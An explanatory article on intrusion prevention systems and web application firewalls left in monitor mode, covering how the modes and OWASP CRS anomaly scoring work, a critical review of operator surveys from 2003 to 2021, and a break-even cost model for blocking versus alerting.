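# Intrusion prevention systems in monitor mode and operators' reluctance to block

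## What do intrusion prevention systems and web application firewalls do in monitor mode?

An intrusion prevention system (IPS) is a device or program that network traffic passes through and that can drop traffic it identifies as an attack. A web application firewall (WAF) sits in front of a website or programming interface, where it inspects web requests and can block them. The older intrusion detection system (IDS) inspects traffic and raises alerts but doesn't block anything itself. IPSs and WAFs usually have a monitor mode, in which they act much like an IDS, recording suspected attacks but letting them through. In blocking mode, they stop traffic that matches their rules, which are the individual tests they apply to it (vendors also call these signatures or filters). Organisations buy these products to stop attacks, but many have left them in monitor mode, some for years.

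The usual reference on the subject is the *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* (Scarfone and Mell, 2007), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide distinguishes an IPS from an IDS only by the IPS's ability to try to stop a detected threat from succeeding. Administrators can usually turn that ability off, and the IPS then functions as an IDS. A July 2022 note on the guide's web page says that NIST retired a 2012 draft revision without finalizing it. Some of what the guide says about products is out of date, but its account of the modes still agrees with current product manuals.

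### A copy of the traffic, or the traffic itself

A passive sensor reads a copy of network traffic. The copy may come from a spanning port, which is a socket on a network switch that repeats everything passing through the switch, or from a tap on the cable itself. The original packets continue to their destination, so the sensor can't reliably stop them. It can send reset packets to both ends of a connection, signaling to each that the other has closed it. Scarfone and Mell report that the resets often arrive too late, that they work only on TCP traffic (TCP is the protocol behind most web and mail connections), and that the technique had already fallen out of wide use. A passive sensor can also instruct a firewall to block the attacker's address.

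Traffic has to pass through an inline sensor, which can drop packets, limit the bandwidth a protocol uses, or remove an infected attachment from an email and send the rest on. The sensor can also slow the network down or break it.

Enterprise Networking Planet's *Network Intrusion Prevention Buyer's Guide* warns that an inline IPS does not always block, and describes administrators who start theirs in an "IDS-only mode" to see what it detects. Scarfone and Mell generally advise putting a sensor inline if it will block and leaving it passive if it will not. A device in monitor mode can be inline without blocking, so its owner accepts the risk of having another machine in the traffic path and gets alerts in return. This arrangement makes most sense as a stage on the way to blocking.

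A WAF inspects the contents of web requests. According to Microsoft's *Configure Web Application Firewall policies*, a training page for its Azure cloud, the filter reads query strings (the part of a web address after the question mark), headers, cookies and the request body. A network sensor often cannot see any of this, because it cannot detect attacks inside encrypted traffic unless the operator places it where the traffic has already been decrypted.

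### One request through a web application firewall

Suppose a shop's product pages have addresses ending in `id=1`, where 1 is the product number. An attacker requests the same page with the value `1 OR 1=1--`. If the shop's software pastes that value straight into a database query, the database will look for records where the number is 1 or 1 equals 1, which matches every record. The two hyphens make the database ignore whatever the programmer wrote after that point. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language used to query databases.

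OWASP CRS's *A new rule to prevent SQL in JSON* (2023) shows what happens when a request of this kind reaches a firewall. OWASP CRS is a free set of rules for ModSecurity, an open-source WAF engine, and other compatible firewalls. The example is fairly representative because Microsoft bases its managed rules on OWASP CRS, and Cloudflare, which runs a network in front of other companies' websites, offers a version of it.

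The firewall splits the request into fields and decodes them, turning the plus signs that stand for spaces in a web address back into spaces. It then runs its rules over each field, and three rules match. One uses libinjection, a software library that recognises database commands in ordinary input. Another looks for comparisons such as `1=1`, and the third is a more general test for SQL injection.

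None of these matches stops the request by itself. According to OWASP CRS's *Anomaly Scoring*, which describes version 3 of the rules, each match adds points to a running total: 5 for a critical rule, 4 for an error, 3 for a warning and 2 for a notice. Three critical matches therefore give 15. Once all the rules for incoming requests have run, the firewall refuses the request if the total has reached a threshold, normally 5. The test in the example used paranoia level 2, the second of four progressively stricter settings. At level 1, only the libinjection rule among the three would have run, and its 5 points would have just met the threshold.

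If a request matches a rule while Azure's firewall is in blocking mode, the sender gets a 403 ("forbidden") error page and the shop's software never receives the request. In monitor mode, the firewall applies the same rules and logs the match, but lets the request through to the shop. The log entry typically gives the number of each matching rule, the text that triggered it and the address requested.

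An injection that reaches the application does nothing if the shop's programmers wrote the page so that the database treats the value purely as data. Otherwise, the attacker may have the customer list before anyone opens the log.

OWASP CRS also scores the application's response and withholds it if the score reaches a threshold, which is 4 by default. By then the application has handled the request, so this check can keep stolen data from leaving but cannot undo a command that changed the database.

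### What "in blocking mode" can mean

Vendors have no common name for monitor mode. Microsoft's *Azure Web Application Firewall on Azure Front Door* uses Detection for monitor mode and Prevention for blocking. Amazon's AWS has a Count action, which records matches without changing how the request is handled. Avi Networks' *iWAF in Anomaly Scoring Mode* distinguishes "detection only" from "enforcement", and the NIST guide uses the terms learning and simulation mode. The default mode also varies, even within one company. Microsoft's *Use Front Door WAF policy in prevention mode* gives prevention as the default for Front Door, whereas Microsoft's page on the managed rules for Application Gateway, another of its firewalls, gives Detection as their starting mode.

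An operator can set one mode for a whole device or, on Azure's Application Gateway, give each website behind the same firewall its own policy with its own mode. Microsoft recommends separate policies when one site's legitimate traffic would set off false alarms under another site's rules. A company could then truthfully report that its firewall blocks attacks, even if the firewall only logs attacks on the company's payment page.

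Operators can often choose between monitoring and blocking for each rule. In AWS's firewall, an operator can set one rule, or a whole group, to Count while the others block. On Azure Front Door, a firewall in Prevention mode takes the action each rule specifies, which can be to log. Scarfone and Mell write that administrators of network sensors usually enable or disable prevention for each type of alert. Blocking on the most trusted rules and only alerting on the rest is an ordinary configuration.

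According to OWASP CRS, operators commonly start a new installation in blocking mode with the threshold set very high, even at 10,000, and then lower it step by step. Christian Folini developed this method and wrote a popular tutorial on it. Such a firewall is nominally in blocking mode, but at a threshold of 10,000 it would let through the injection request above, which scored 15 points.

Smaller differences between thresholds can also determine whether the firewall acts on a request. In Cloudflare's *Evaluation example*, a request scores 26, so the firewall challenges the visitor (rather than blocking the request) at a threshold of 25 but not at 40. High thresholds also weaken some defences more than others. More than 50 rules in the OWASP set cover SQL injection, and a real attempt easily scores 15 or 20, but a rare attack on the web protocol may match only one rule and score 5. Any threshold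 above 5 lets that attack through, which is why the project tells operators to aim for 5.

Researchers who ask in a survey only whether a firewall is in blocking mode may get the same yes from an operator who blocks on every rule at a threshold of 5, one who blocks on a dozen trusted rules, and one who has not yet lowered the threshold from 10,000.

### False alarms, missed attacks and failed devices

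A false positive is legitimate traffic or activity that the system identifies as an attack. A false negative is an attack that it fails to detect. Scarfone and Mell say that no system can eliminate either, and that reducing one usually increases the other. Tuning means adjusting rules, thresholds and exceptions so that legitimate traffic no longer matches, but it helps only up to a point.

The injection example shows why. A Microsoft troubleshooting page includes the log of a blocked request that contained the string `1=1` and matched the same rule for always-true comparisons. The page treats this request as legitimate traffic and explains how to exempt it or switch the rule off. Whether the same characters are an attack depends on who sent them, why, and what the application does with them. In another Microsoft example, a login token contains characters that resemble SQL. A firewall that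 blocked on that match would lock out every user of the site.

Vendors sometimes define false positives and false negatives by what the firewall did rather than by what it recognised. Cloudflare defines a false negative as a malicious request that the firewall did not mitigate and that reached the server. Taken literally, this definition counts every attack that a firewall in monitor mode correctly identifies and lets through as a false negative. NIST's definition, which concerns recognition alone, is better for comparing the two modes because it separates the quality of the rules from what the operator does with them. With the same rules, a false positive takes some of an analyst's time in monitor mode and turns a customer away in blocking mode. A recognised attack in monitor mode has the same immediate effect as an unrecognised one, but it is logged, so someone can act on it later.

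An inline device can also do harm by crashing or losing power, even if it classifies traffic correctly. If the device is fail-open, traffic then continues past it unchecked, so the business keeps running without its protection. If it is fail-closed, traffic stops, which blocks legitimate users as well as attackers.

Overload presents a milder form of the same choice. A passive sensor that cannot keep up misses packets and perhaps an attack, but does not disrupt the network. An overloaded inline sensor can disrupt connections by dropping packets, or delay traffic by processing it slowly. Scarfone and Mell therefore advise buying inline sensors that can recognise a heavy load and then either pass some traffic with little or no analysis or drop the least important traffic. Attackers can also overload a sensor deliberately, since a flood of traffic or a stream of oddly fragmented packets may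 exhaust or crash it. If the sensor fails open, attacks can then pass through it.

Monitor mode does not remove this risk. An inline device that only alerts can still crash or fall behind, and an operator who wants to rule out that kind of trouble has to move the sensor out of the path altogether. (Even that is not quite free, since installing a tap generally means some downtime.)

### What monitor mode is for

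The most common good reason to run a system in monitor mode for a while is to test its rules before they can block legitimate traffic. Scarfone and Mell describe a simulation mode in which the sensor suppresses every preventive action and indicates when it would have taken one. They suggest starting with only a few sensors, with prevention disabled, because a new installation is likely to produce many false positives and the same ones tend to recur from sensor to sensor. Microsoft recommends running one to two weeks of representative traffic in Detection mode, reviewing the logs, adding narrow exceptions for confirmed false positives, and then switching to Prevention mode.

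AWS says Count mode generally produces more matches than live operation, because a rule that only counts does not end the inspection, so later rules may match the same request. An operator who treats every match as a blocked customer will therefore overestimate the harm blocking would do.

Systems that use anomaly-based detection also need time to learn what normal traffic looks like. They build a first profile of usual behaviour over a training period of days or sometimes weeks, and compare current activity with it. Scarfone and Mell note that the training period may miss a large file transfer that happens only once a month, which will then look like an attack when it occurs. They also note that if an intrusion is already under way during training, the system may learn to treat it as normal.

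Staff also use the logs to check whether an alert was genuine, investigate incidents and show management what threats the organisation faces. But blocking mode also writes logs, so wanting evidence is a weak reason to let attacks through. It is a stronger reason where blocking leaves the log incomplete. For example, OWASP CRS has an optional setting that rejects a request as soon as its headers score high enough. The firewall then never inspects the body, so the log misses any further signs of attack or false positives.

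The manuals treat monitor mode as a temporary stage for testing and learning, though a new application or set of rules may start it again. Microsoft calls Prevention the production configuration and warns, on a separate page of recommendations, that a firewall in Detection mode leaves applications exposed. AWS tells operators who have moved their rules to Block to set an alarm for a sudden rise in blocked requests, keep a procedure for returning quickly to Count, and continue watching for at least two weeks. AWS also warns in *Testing and tuning* that returning even a single rule to Count because it was blocking legitimate traffic can let in the attacks it used to stop.

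## How many operators have left blocking off?

On 11 June 2003 Gartner, a technology research firm, called intrusion detection systems "a market failure" and said that intrusion prevention systems had "also stalled". Gartner expected both to be obsolete by 2005 (Bekker, *Gartner*, 2003) and told buyers to spend their money on good firewalls. Richard Stiennon, the analyst who made the announcement, thought firewalls would take over inspecting packet contents and blocking malicious traffic.

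Gartner complained that intrusion detection systems raised false alarms and missed attacks, that staff had to monitor them, that responding to the incidents they reported was laborious, and that they could not keep up with traffic faster than 600 megabits per second. The first three complaints also apply to an IPS in monitor mode, since somebody has to read its alerts. But Gartner was assessing a market and did not count how many owners had switched blocking on.

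### The dispute over Gartner's verdict

Companies that sold detection systems replied the same day. Fisher (2003), in *IDS*, quotes Martin Roesch, who wrote the open-source IDS Snort and founded Sourcefire to sell products based on it. Roesch said Gartner was telling companies to remove a layer of defence and was wrong to think detection could not improve. Tim McCormick of Internet Security Systems, which had built a $240 million business on detection, agreed with Gartner that several security functions were merging into one device but still saw value in detection.

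Security service providers and practitioners also objected. Credit Union Times' *Gartner report slams IT security standby* (2003) describes sharp disagreement from several companies that provided security services to credit unions. On an IDS mailing list, Lyman (2003) argued in *Recent anti-NIDS Gartner article* that intrusion detection is a process and that products only support it.

A few months later, in an interview with Fisher in *Snort Author Stands by IDS*, Roesch accepted Gartner's complaints about the quality and amount of data that an IDS produces, but rejected its conclusion. He said many so-called false positives were real attacks aimed at the wrong machine, such as the Code Red worm, which infected Microsoft web servers, attacking a Linux server. Such alerts waste an analyst's time, but blocking the traffic would have hurt nobody, so a customer tired of them had, if anything,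 a reason to block more.

Roesch disagreed, saying that prevention had so many deployment problems that nobody would bet the stability of their network on it. He sold detection, so he had an interest in saying this, but companies moving into prevention heard much the same from customers. According to SC Media's *IDS and Gartner*, which revisited the dispute a year after the announcement, some customers did not trust an IPS to drop traffic that might have been a legitimate transaction. John Harrison, a product manager at the security company Symantec, had talked to chief information officers at large banks who wanted to be sure that a block would never go wrong during a second in which the bank was processing a million dollars.

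NFR Security, another IDS company, was about to launch an IPS that gave each detected threat a trust score. The device would drop known threats, which scored high, and leave the rest to a security analyst. Customers could adjust the scores over time. NFR was in effect offering selective blocking to address its customers' distrust.

Stiennon, John Pescatore and Ant Allan wrote Gartner's full report, "Intrusion Detection Should Be a Function, Not a Product", which was published in July 2003. Greenemeier (2006), in *Was Gartner the IDS Market's Terminator*, describes a Pentagon meeting that month where officials from the armed forces and several civilian departments discussed Gartner's advice with IDS vendors. Stiennon says the Pentagon then took detection off its list of technology priorities and added prevention. Greg Shipley, a consultant who also attended, says the Pentagon considered removing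 detection but never did. Stiennon told Greenemeier he would not change a word of the report, because he saw little use in learning about an attack unless something could act on the information.

Stiennon and Roesch agreed that customers were not taking up prevention, though they disagreed about almost everything else. Neither estimated how many customers this included, and the later surveys that tried to all had sponsors with something to sell.

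### Inline but only alerting, 2008

In 2008 Infonetics Research, a market research firm, interviewed 169 people who managed IPSs for their organisations, which had 9,418 employees on average. TippingPoint, an IPS vendor, commissioned the study, which covered its own product and those of four rivals. Infonetics asked whether customers used the full blocking ability of their devices and, if not, why.

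The technology news site TahawulTech reports that 91% of TippingPoint's customers in the study ran the device inline, compared with 70% of Cisco's, 67% of IBM's and McAfee's, and about 55% of Sourcefire's. The study included 77 Cisco customers, 38 of TippingPoint's, 36 of IBM's, 26 of McAfee's and 15 of Sourcefire's. These add up to 192, so some people must have answered for more than one product. The average across vendors, weighted by number of customers, is roughly 72% inline.

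TippingPoint's lead over its rivals is the least reliable part of the study, because TippingPoint paid for the study and then advertised the result. Some of the groups were also very small. Only 15 respondents were Sourcefire customers, so each one changes that group's percentage by almost seven points. The two accounts of the study also differ on what Infonetics counted. TippingPoint's press release says respondents had over 90% of their devices inline, whereas TahawulTech refers to customers. In a count of customers, a company with nine of its ten devices inline could be recorded as either inline or not.

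An inline device can still let every attack through, so the figures on rules (which the study called filters) are more useful. Customers of IBM, Cisco and McAfee had roughly equal numbers of blocking and alert-only rules. TippingPoint reported that over 70% of the rules its customers had activated were blocking rules, the highest share of the five. Even by the sponsor's own account, up to 30% of its customers' active rules only raised alerts. These figures exclude rules that customers had never activated. There may have been many, because customers applied only 40% to 74% of vendors' updates, depending on the product.

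Respondents who kept their IPS out of the traffic path cited reliability, throughput, delays to traffic and false positives. Only the last of these concerns the accuracy of the rules, so more accurate rules would not have removed the other three.

Stiennon, by then an independent analyst, told TahawulTech that customers usually tested new rules in a lab because some broke applications, and that they sometimes never deployed the rules. Pescatore, still at Gartner, had not seen the survey but said the firm's clients could take up to a year to become confident enough to block inline. Jeff Wilson, who ran the study for Infonetics, concluded that IPS users were still very cautious.

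### Three answers from one year

Two surveys published in 2013 show how much the wording of a question affects the answer. In February, the Ponemon Institute, a research firm specialising in privacy and security surveys, published *Efficacy of Emerging Network Security Technologies* for Juniper Networks, which sells network equipment. The study covers 4,774 IT and security staff in nine countries, 3.4% of the 141,493 approached. Asked whether their organisation deployed its web application firewall (WAF) in blocking mode, 42% said yes, 53% said no and 5% were unsure.

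Far fewer than 4,774 people answered this question, because the institute put it only to those who had ticked "WAF" in a list of technologies, and at most 1,907 had done so. The list also covered technologies that an organisation planned to use within the next 12 months, so some of the people who said no may not have had a firewall yet. If so, the share of actual users who blocked was higher than 42%. The response rate was also so low that the respondents may differ from the people who ignored the invitation, as the institute warns.

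The institute then asked those who had said no for their reasons, of which they could choose several:

| Reason for not running the WAF in blocking mode | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| High false positives sometimes block real customers | 60% |
| Blocking rules are too difficult to set and update | 54% |
| Too little time to interpret and handle blocked traffic | 48% |
| Too few experts to interpret blocked traffic | 36% |
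| Other | 2% |

The percentages add up to about 200, so respondents chose about two reasons each on average. False positives came first, but the next three reasons are all about labour and skill. This suggests that many operators saw blocking as ongoing work they could not staff, as much as a risk to their customers. The institute comments that the biggest concern was the effect on revenue, but this goes beyond the evidence because the questionnaire had no such option. It also had no option for slow traffic or failing devices, which IPS managers had mentioned as worries in 2008. WAF operators may have shared those worries, although only 2% chose "other".

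False positives were the most popular explanation for leaving blocking off, but only 38% of respondents in the wider survey gave a high rating to reducing them, the lowest share for any of the nine security priorities listed. Many people in the wider survey had no WAF, so this result does not contradict the table. It is still some reason to doubt that false positives were a pressing matter throughout these organisations.

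The survey also found reluctance to enforce beyond WAFs. Next-generation firewalls sit between networks and can control individual applications. Of the people who answered for one of these, 53% said its application control was set for "monitoring and reporting only", though they could tick other uses as well. And 47% of respondents said their organisation was uncomfortable blocking internet addresses as a security measure. Two-thirds of those gave the possibility of blocking legitimate traffic as a reason.

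The SANS Institute's *Not Your Fathers IPS* (2013) reports on a survey with 439 responses. Hewlett-Packard, which by then sold the TippingPoint products, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 80% used some automatic blocking, but only 11% had their IPS block automatically for all of their traffic, and 28% reserved automatic blocking for events that they could block with great assurance.

SANS appears to count the 11% and the 28% within the 80%. If so, another 41% blocked more than what they were sure of but not across all their traffic, and about 20% did no automatic blocking. The SANS survey is the most informative of the five despite its small sample, because it is the only one whose question separated full from partial blocking. Respondents who blocked across all their traffic did not necessarily have every rule set to block.

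Respondents told SANS that they needed more information than their IPS gave them before they could confidently turn on automatic blocking. For the next generation of products, 79% wanted the device to have more information about the applications it protected, 67% wanted more context and 57% wanted more awareness of content. Rob VandenBrink, who wrote the report, was surprised that people asked above all for more data while the industry was moving towards simpler products. Roesch's example from 2003 shows why more data would help. If a device has a record of which machines run Linux, it can classify a Code Red attack on one of them as harmless. Similarly, a device with information about what normal requests to an application look like is less likely to block them. The finding also suited Hewlett-Packard, which could offer such features in its next product.

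In late 2013, one could have reported that 11%, 42% or 80% of operators blocked attacks. The 42% figure was for web application firewalls, and the other two were for IPSs. The 11% and 80% figures differ only because they require different amounts of blocking for an operator to be counted.

### The 22% of 2019

In 2019 the Ponemon Institute ran another survey about WAFs, this time for Cequence Security, which sells protection for web applications. *Most Organizations Are Dissatisfied With Their Web Application Firewalls (WAFs)* (2019) says that all 595 respondents, who worked in organisations across the United States, were responsible for WAF deployments. They were therefore better placed than the general IT staff surveyed in 2013 to know which mode their WAFs ran in.

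In *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, the founder's own summary of the study, Ponemon reports that 22% of the WAFs in these organisations both detected and blocked attacks. His heading for this finding is that most WAFs only detect attacks.

It is less clear what the other 78% did. Schwartz (2019), in *Web Application Firewalls Aren't Doing the Job, Survey Finds*, writes that 43% of respondents used their WAF to generate alerts, 35% for "detection and blocking", and 22% for "both functions". These categories make no sense as worded, because "detection and blocking" already covers both functions. Poremba (2019), writing for IBM, says that 43% used the WAF only to generate alerts, not to block.

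There are two possible corrections to the split. The 35% may have used their WAF only to block, without relying on its alerts. In that case 57% of WAFs blocked, and Ponemon's heading is wrong, because the 43% that only raised alerts were a minority. Or the 35% may have detected attacks without blocking them. Then only 22% blocked and the heading is right, but it is hard to see how detecting attacks differed from generating alerts. Ponemon's summary supports the lower figure, and he had the data. The complete findings are in an appendix to the full report, Cequence Security's *The State of Web Application Firewalls*, which the company distributes through a registration form. Until someone checks the wording there, 22% is the figure to quote, with a warning that the true figure may be 57%.

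The same doubt applies to the Ponemon study's best-known result, that 65% of respondents said attacks had bypassed their WAF frequently or sometimes in the past year. Cequence presented this as evidence that WAFs were failing, but the 65% includes both respondents whose WAFs had poor rules and respondents whose WAFs were not set to block.

### How 91% came to be "in monitor mode or off"

In March 2021 Enterprise Strategy Group (ESG), another research firm, surveyed 500 people in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region for Fastly, which sells a WAF. *Reaching the Tipping Point of Web Application and API Security* (Grady and DeMattia, 2021) reports that 61% of respondents were IT and security staff and 39% were developers or engineering leaders. Three-quarters worked in organisations with at least 1,000 employees.

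ESG asked respondents what their organisation had done in the last 12 months because of false positives from its web application and API security tools (an API is an interface through which programs exchange data). Of the respondents, 53% said it had configured tools to run in log or monitor mode, 12% said it had turned tools off, another 26% said it had done both, and 9% chose "none of the above".

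The first three groups add up to 91%. Fastly's *Blocking Advanced Web Attacks with a Next-Gen WAF*, a marketing page still full of placeholder text, claims that 91% "run in log or monitor mode only, or shut their WAF off completely", but ESG did not measure this.

ESG asked about actions over a year, but Fastly presented these as a permanent state. ESG's respondents used 11 web and API security tools on average, of which the WAF might be only one, and ESG did not ask how many of them had changed mode. A retailer that switched one of its 11 tools to monitor mode on a Friday, corrected a faulty rule and went back to blocking on Monday would count in ESG's 53%, and so in Fastly's 91%, although all of its tools blocked attacks for most of the year. AWS's manual recommends keeping a procedure for this kind of temporary switch.

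The remaining 9% can't be taken as the organisations that block either, because a company that had left all its tools in monitor mode since installing them years earlier might have taken no action in the last 12 months and so chosen "none of the above". ESG's figures therefore set no upper or lower limit on how many operators were blocking in 2021. In ESG's survey, 79% of organisations had put at least one tool into monitor mode within a year because of false positives, and 38% had turned at least one off. If that is even roughly right, a move to blocking mode is often not permanent.

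Grady and DeMattia write that 82% of respondents to ESG's survey said their organisation had turned tools off less than a month after deploying them. Only 38% had reported turning any off in the past year, so the 82% presumably refers to a smaller group or a longer period. The paper also says that more than nine in ten respondents would prefer blocking mode if they could dramatically reduce false positives. Of the 232 people asked, 32% answered "definitely" and 60% "probably". It is easy to say yes to a hypothetical that removes the main drawback of blocking, so the answer is weak evidence of what these organisations would do with a real product. Because the question about what respondents would do mentioned only false positives, the survey cannot show how they compare with delays, staffing or other reasons for leaving blocking off.

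### Vendors whose customers nearly all block

Some vendors, however, report that most of their own customers do block. Imperva advertises that more than 90% of its WAF customers deploy in blocking mode, but gives no date or method for the figure. Signal Sciences (2019), a WAF company that Fastly bought the following year, claimed that 95% of its customers ran in "full blocking mode" and that the rest of the industry reported only 10% to 15%.

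These claims are hard to reconcile, because Signal Sciences' "rest of the industry" includes Imperva. If 90% of Imperva's firewalls were blocking, the rest of the industry could average 15% only if Imperva had at most a sixth of that market. If it had a full sixth, no other company's customers could have been blocking. The two companies may have counted different things at different times, but a reader who believes one of them has good reason to doubt the other.

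A high figure is possible, though. A company that runs its customers' firewalls as a cloud service can look up the mode of each one, which is better evidence than a questionnaire. People who choose a product because it promises safe blocking are more likely to switch blocking on. The vendor also decides how much blocking a customer must do to be counted. If it doesn't disclose that definition, a buyer can learn little from "90% of customers block" about how many attacks those firewalls stop, even if the figure is true.

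### What the figures support

Configuration data from cloud accounts would answer the question better than any of these surveys, because it would not depend on anyone's memory or on who replied to an invitation. Microsoft or AWS could count how many of their customers' firewalls block, on which rules and for how much traffic. The count would need to exclude test systems and, for firewalls that block requests whose points reach a threshold, record that threshold. A brief search found no published figures of this kind and no survey from 2025 or 2026 that asked about the mode.

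CyCognito's *More Than Half of Enterprise External Assets Lack WAF Protection* (2025) analysed over 500,000 internet-facing assets of Forbes Global 2000 companies and found that 52.3% of those in the cloud had no WAF. It did not measure whether the WAFs it found were set to block. The result is still a useful caution, because a company can truthfully say that its WAF is in blocking mode while half of its websites have no WAF.

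The older surveys cannot show whether blocking has become more or less common, because they asked different questions. One asked about organisations, another about firewalls, one about position in the network, one about mode and one about what people had done over the past year. Blocking appears to have collapsed if the 42% of 2013 is compared with the 22% of 2019 and the 9% left over in 2021, but it appears to have grown if the roughly 72% who ran an IPS inline in 2008 are compared with the 80% who used some automatic blocking in 2013.

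The sponsors' interests give reason to suspect that the low figures for blocking are too low, though there is no way to say by how much. All five sponsors sold security products, and most could gain from evidence that customers did not trust what they already had.

There is fairly good evidence that partial blocking was common among IPS operators and full blocking was rare. SANS found both directly, and its results are consistent with the mixture of blocking and alert-only rules that Infonetics found five years earlier. The evidence for WAFs is weaker because none of the surveys asked how many rules blocked or at what threshold. When the Ponemon Institute asked about blocking mode in 2013, 42% of respondents said they used it. Anyone who blocked on everything would presumably have said yes, so at most 42% of respondents did so.

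## When does it pay to block rather than alert?

In 2013, operators of web application firewalls most often cited false positives as their reason for leaving blocking off. A rule that wrongly matches only one legitimate request in a thousand can still produce enough false positives to deter them, because nearly all traffic is legitimate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this point to intrusion detection. The journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces it with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. In a million people, 99 of the 100 who are ill would test positive, but so would 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is the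 mistake of judging such a result by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the disease is.

Axelsson then imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, of which 20 come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Missed intrusions lower this percentage much less. If the detector caught only 70% of intrusions and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, 58% of its alarms would still be real.

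The same arithmetic applies to a firewall. Suppose, for illustration, that a website receives 10 million requests a day, 1,000 of them attacks. Its firewall detects 90% of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of the legitimate requests. That gives 900 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so about 8% of alarms are real. Detecting every attack would raise that share only to 9%, but flagging a tenth as many legitimate requests would raise it to 47%.

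Axelsson found no experiments on intrusion detection staff, but studies of control rooms in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half its alarms are false. A high share of false alarms is therefore a problem in monitor mode too, because staff may come to ignore the alerts.

### The break-even probability

Let P be the chance that an alarm is real, C the cost of blocking something legitimate, L the loss from an attack that gets through, and r the chance that a person acting on the alert stops the attack in time. If the system blocks, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − P, at an expected cost of (1 − P)C. If it only alerts, the expected cost is P(1 − r)L, because the loss occurs only when the alarm is real and nobody stops the attack in time. Blocking is cheaper when

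P > C / (C + (1 − r)L).

The right-hand side is the break-even probability. The formula leaves out the cost of handling alerts and assumes that a block always stops the attack and that a timely response prevents the whole loss.

Suppose that blocking legitimate traffic costs C = 20 and an attack that nobody stops costs L = 50. If a company's staff stop 80% of attacks in time, an attack that the system lets through costs 10 on average, and the break-even probability that an alarm is real is 20/30, or 67%. If another company's staff stop only 10%, the average cost is 45 and the break-even probability is 20/65, or 31%. A rule whose alarms are real half the time should therefore only alert at the first company but block at the second. Slow or absent human response and faster attacks both strengthen the case for blocking, because staff stop fewer attacks in time.

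Two of the reasons operators gave in 2013 for leaving blocking off, too little time and too few experts, therefore seem odd. A company short of both probably can't act on alerts in time either, so its r is low and it has more reason than most to block. Its best argument for leaving blocking off is that wrongful blocks would last longer with nobody to correct them, which raises C.

Hiring more people does not raise r to 1. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models alert triage and assumes that analysts judge alerts correctly 90% of the time. When they review every alert instead of 12% of them, the probability of a false alarm leading to action falls from 12.6% to 0.7%. But the probability of detecting an attack also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because the analysts dismiss some real attacks.

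At C = 20 and L = 50, the break-even probability would be 80% if r were 0.9 and 29% if nobody responded. The website in the example, where 8% of alarms are real, should therefore not block on every rule, however slow its staff are. Blocking on all of them would be worthwhile only if the average loss from an attack let through, (1 − r)L, were more than 11 times C.

Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, used a decision tree to derive a more general version. They compared the expected costs of never responding, responding to alarms, and treating every session as an intrusion. The option with the lowest expected cost depends on how common intrusions are, how accurate the detector is, and the ratio of the cost of not responding to an intrusion to the cost of responding to a false alarm. In the terms used above, that ratio is (1 − r)L/C, and the break-even probability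 is 1/(1 + ratio).

They worked through an example based on a 1998 test of detectors for DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts. If a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best setting of one detector caught 72% of intrusions and raised false alarms on 15 sessions in 100,000. About 24% of its alarms would be real, far above the break-even probability of 0.2%, so the operator should respond to them. Responding cuts the expected cost per session from about 0.033 to 0.009 times the cost of a false alarm.

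This result depends largely on the ratio of 500, which Ulvila and Gaffney chose as an example. That ratio might be about right if responding means that an analyst spends half an hour on an alarm, but much too high for many websites if it means refusing a customer's order. Their figures don't show that the operator should block, because they count both investigation and disconnection as responses and assume that a response is immediate and effective. At the same ratio, their model also recommends treating every session as an intrusion once more than 0.7% of sessions are intrusions. Blocking every session would drive away all of a business's customers, which is a reason not to hold the cost of a false alarm constant at that extreme.

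### One rule at a time

The 8% in the website example is an average across all the firewall's rules, some of which may be far more reliable than others. Suppose three rules produce the alarms, each request matches only one of them, and the costs are still 20 and 50:

| Rule | Real alarms | False alarms | Share real | Cost of blocking | Cost of alerting at r = 0.8 | Cost of alerting at r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
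| First | 500 | 50 | 91% | 1,000 | 5,000 | 22,500 |
| Second | 300 | 450 | 40% | 9,000 | 3,000 | 13,500 |
| Third | 100 | 9,500 | 1% | 190,000 | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| All three | 900 | 10,000 | 8% | 200,000 | 9,000 | 40,500 |

An operator with one switch for the whole device should choose monitor mode at either value of r, even though this lets through 500 attacks a day that the first rule identified with 91% reliability. With a separate setting for each rule, an operator whose staff respond well should block on the first rule only, which lowers the daily cost from 9,000 to 5,000. If r is 0.1, the operator should block on both rules, which lowers the daily cost from 40,500 to 14,500.

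In this calculation, selective blocking never costs more than the better of the two device-wide settings, because each rule gets whichever mode is cheaper for it. It costs less unless all the rules fall on the same side of the break-even probability. So the partial blocking that surveys found among IPS operators may well have been good policy, at least where the operators chose the right rules to block.

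C and L can also vary between rules. A rule protecting a page with a known, unpatched flaw guards against a larger loss than one for software the company doesn't use. At L = 50,000 and r = 0.8, the break-even probability falls to 0.2%, so blocking pays even if nearly every alarm is false.

Some firewalls, such as those running the OWASP rules, add up points to give a score, and the operator can make the same comparison for each range of scores. Two thresholds are then better than one, because the firewall can block traffic that scores above the higher threshold and send an alert for traffic that scores between the two. *Improving Intrusion Prevention Models* develops dual-threshold and dual-filter approaches to ease the trade-off between false positives and false negatives.

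Requiring two detectors to agree can also make alarms reliable enough to block on. Ulvila and Gaffney found that when intrusions are very rare, it is best to respond only if two independent detectors both raise an alarm, and when intrusions are more common, to respond if either does. Over 99% of the joint alarms from two detectors like the one in their example would be real. The calculation assumes that the detectors make unrelated mistakes. Three SQL injection rules that all match the characters `1=1` will tend to flag the same harmless requests.

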